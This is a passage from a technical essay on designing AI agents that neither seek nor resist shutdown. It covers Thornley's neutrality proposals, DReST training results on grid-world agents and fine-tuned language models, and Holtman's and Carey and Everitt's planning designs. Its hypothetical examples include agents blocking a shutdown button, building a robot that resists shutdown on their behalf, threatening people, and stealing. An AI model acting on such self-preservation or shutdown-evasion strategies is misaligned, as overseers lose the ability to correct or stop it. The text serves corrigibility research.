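The model also has to distinguish shutdown from other endings. Thornley describes a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a busy road immediately or wait one step for a gap in the traffic. Crossing immediately gives a 50% chance of earning 4 points and a 50% chance of being hit and earning nothing. Waiting earns 3 points for certain. The shutdown signal will come at step 5 either way, so both options have the same run length, and the neutral robot waits.

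This works because Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. A model with a single end-of-run flag can't make that distinction. If the planner ignored the flag, the cleaner would no longer try to avoid falling down the stairs. If engineers gave the model two flags, predicting the wrong one could still matter. The cleaner would also have a reason to stop its owner from pulling out its battery, unless the engineers counted that as shutdown too.

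### Delaying shutdown as a side effect

A neutral agent can make shutdown harder without trying to. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. The cleaner could similarly go under the bed because the floor there was dusty. If cleaning there earned 1.3 per step, the ten-step trip would score about 53 and beat staying put, even though the planner gave no weight to the owner being unable to reach the cleaner. The planner would choose the same trip if it wrongly predicted the dust.

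Thornley suggests giving people several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This should work well when blocking shutdown is only a side effect, because the agent isn't looking for places where every method fails. For the cleaner, a phone app that worked under the bed would be enough.

If hiding leaves a neutral agent no worse off at any run length, the agent has no reason either to hide or not to, and it might choose at random. Engineers can give it a reason not to resist shutdown, for example by training it to dislike resisting. Thornley points out that even a weak and unreliable dislike would help.

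An agent might also arrange resistance in advance. Suppose half of an agent's days are lucrative, but on those days people will probably shut it down early. It could build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf only on lucrative days. Long runs would then be lucrative more often, which raises the expected earnings of a long run in Thornley's example from $2.50 to $3.33. The short run still earns $2, so an agent following Neutrality would build the robot if it were free. If the robot costs $1, an agent following Neutrality+ would not build it, because building it scores 3.33 and not building it scores 4.50. If the agent can't build the robot before it learns what kind of day it is, it has no reason to resist afterwards. A planner that imposed run lengths would see no benefit in the robot, even if it were free.

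### When the model rules out a run length

Neutrality applies only to choices between lotteries that give positive probability to the same run lengths. Thornley argues that competent agents will always face such choices. An agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way can't raise a probability from zero, however strong the evidence, so a competent agent shouldn't give zero probability to any length that might occur.

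A learned world model can easily break this rule. In the running example, the model predicts no hazard under the bed. The cleaner might be shut down during the ten steps on the way, but once it arrives, the predicted run never ends, whereas if it stays put, the run could end at any step. The two plans share only some of their possible lengths, so an agent that satisfies POST has no preference between them and might hide half the time. If the model predicted a hazard of one in a million under the bed instead of zero, the same agent would stay put.

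Zeros could come from rounding, from a hand-written rule for when runs end, or from testing each plan on too few imagined runs. With a 1% hazard, only about 0.6% of runs end at exactly the 50th step, so a planner would need roughly 16,000 imagined runs to get 100 of that length. With far fewer runs, its estimates for each length would be noisy, and it would tend to pick plans whose imagined runs happened to turn out well.

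Engineers could make the plans comparable again by setting a small minimum hazard for every step. They could also have the planner impose the run lengths, so that it wouldn't matter which lengths were possible under the model.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training agents to satisfy POST. It is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't remember earlier rounds. In each game, it collects coins before time runs out, and can press a button to delay the end. The reward for a coin of value c in round i is

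λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds with the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so a long run doesn't earn more just because more coins are within reach.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent collects all it can in each of 32 rounds. If it always chooses the same length, its total reward is about 16. If it chooses each length with equal probability, the expected total is about 33. Alternating would also do well, but an agent that can't remember earlier rounds can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

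Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural-network agents on 976 grid worlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 they had never seen. On a neutrality scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths, the PPO agents scored 0.75 and the A2C agents 0.77. Their usefulness scores, which measure the share of available coins collected at the chosen length, were 0.74 and 0.75, or 11% and 18% higher than for agents trained on coins alone. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduced overfitting to the training worlds.

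In later experiments, the same team used DReST to fine-tune two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, the models chose between runs of known length. The test used 500 prompts with an option to make a longer run more likely. This option raised the expected score but lowered the score at every run length, so a neutral agent would never take it:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
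|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The models had never trained on prompts of this kind, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. But the probabilities are well above zero. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved the score at every length, which Neutrality doesn't require.

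### A neutral policy with an ordinary planner

None of these agents used an explicit learned world model. Adding an ordinary planner would probably undo neutrality trained into a policy. Suppose a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4. A policy trained with DReST presses the delay button half the time. A planner like TD-MPC2's could draw candidate plans from this policy, but it would add up the predicted coins and pick the long run every time.

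Background planning could undo the training too. If Dreamer were rewarded for the total number of coins in its imagined runs, further training would favour the delay button again. Engineers could in principle use the DReST reward in imagined runs, but the run lengths would then depend on the model's predicted endings.

Neutrality therefore has to be part of the planner's own objective. For a short-sighted planner, that includes the value estimate Q, which supplies most of the score. If Q were trained on runs in which shutdown ended the reward, it would give safer places higher values, and it would make almost no difference if the planner ignored the hazard in the few steps it predicts. Engineers would have to train Q with the same fixed hazard that the planner uses.

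However, the planner wouldn't need to choose at random. DReST uses random choice to train agents to have no preference between run lengths. When lotteries have the same possible lengths, Neutrality+ gives a definite ranking, so a planner can pick the highest-ranked one in the usual way.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that paying is a waste of money whether or not they end up in jail, overlooking that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that does its best at each run length overlooks that it could run for longer and achieve more.

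In the two-coin game, an ordinary agent earns 4 per round and an agent trained with DReST earns 3 on average. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the coin in the longer run becomes more valuable. But it stays below half of the ordinary agent's earnings when there are two run lengths and the DReST agent chooses them equally often.

The usefulness results don't answer this objection. They compare an agent with the best possible run of the same length, so choosing a short run doesn't lower its score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent would then have to prefer longer runs to get the top score.

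A neutral agent can lose much more when its behaviour affects whether people shut it down. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely, and working only 1%. The expected earnings are about $100 from working and $3 from stealing, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more at either run length. If the driving agents that learned what their passengers disliked had been neutral, they would have had no use for that knowledge.

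Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that people notice in time and can fix, but it is less reassuring if a single theft does lasting damage. He also rejects the comparison with cases like the tax dodger's. The dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas a neutral agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths. This argument defends the agent's consistency but doesn't prevent its user from losing the money.

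How much this matters depends on what engineers count as shutdown. If only a signal from the operator counts, a neutral cleaner can still recharge its battery and avoid the stairs. It gives up only the benefits of delaying that signal, which its engineers largely wanted it to ignore. The more serious drawback is that it won't avoid doing something merely because people would shut it down in response.

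### Planning as if the stop button did nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a design that puts indifference to shutdown into the planner. The agent learns a model from real experience, but plans in an altered version of the world where the stop button has no effect. At each step:

1. The agent updates its model of how the world responds to its actions.
2. It finds the best policy in the altered world, where it can keep acting after somebody presses the button.
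3. It takes that policy's next action in the real world, unless somebody has pressed the real button. In that case it does nothing from then on.

In the running example, this planner treats the hazard as zero everywhere. Staying put scores 100 and either ten-step trip scores about 90, so errors about when people will press the button don't affect its choice. But the planner is too patient. It would go up to 68 steps without reward to double its later reward per step, compared with 34 for a planner that used the usual 1% hazard. Thornley criticises Holtman's earlier work on similar grounds, because an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen makes long-term investments even when it will probably be shut down before they pay off.

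The design has to separate the button from everything else in the model. Holtman does this by treating a stop as an override of the agent's actions, so the learned model only has to predict the results of each action, including doing nothing. If the owner instead pulls out the battery, the model predicts that the cleaner's motors will no longer work, which gives the planner an ordinary reason to prevent the battery's removal.

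The model also has to be right about how people would react. Holtman describes an agent that might threaten people into helping it make paperclips. The button does nothing in the altered world, but the people there still behave as the model predicts real people would. If the model predicts that they give in more readily when they can't reach the button, the planner has an indirect reason to block the button. Holtman recommends that overseers watch for this and press the button before the agent can block it.

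Predictions about what happens after a button press are likely to be especially poor. In the real world, the agent always stops when the button is pressed, so it has no records of working after a press. The planner still has to predict what would happen if it kept working, perhaps for hundreds of steps. Removing the button's effect from the model therefore stops the planner from exploiting hazard errors but makes it rely on predictions that are likely to contain other errors. Holtman lists learning errors among the remaining dangers, since an action that looks best in the altered world could damage the stop mechanism in the real one.

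Another of Holtman's safeguards might catch some of these errors. It stops the agent if the expected value of its best plan exceeds a set limit. Holtman intended it for agents that suddenly become too powerful, but a model error that makes a plan score far too highly would also trigger it. In the example with reward errors, the best-looking spot would score 106 in the altered world, so a limit of 105 would stop the cleaner, though it would also stop a cleaner that had found a plan that really was that good.

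Finally, an agent that plans as if the button did nothing has no reason to keep it working. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, address this with a method called causal indifference. The agent scores each policy twice, once as if people had told it to continue and once as if they had told it to shut down, with a large penalty in the second case if it stays on. It adds the two scores, ignoring how likely each instruction is. This gives it a reason to remain able to obey and to avoid creating other agents that wouldn't. The guarantee holds only if some policy can obey and the people in charge remain vigilant enough to give the instruction when it is needed. A planner using this method would also need a model that correctly predicts which actions lead to shutdown, or it might choose an action that shuts it down only in the model.
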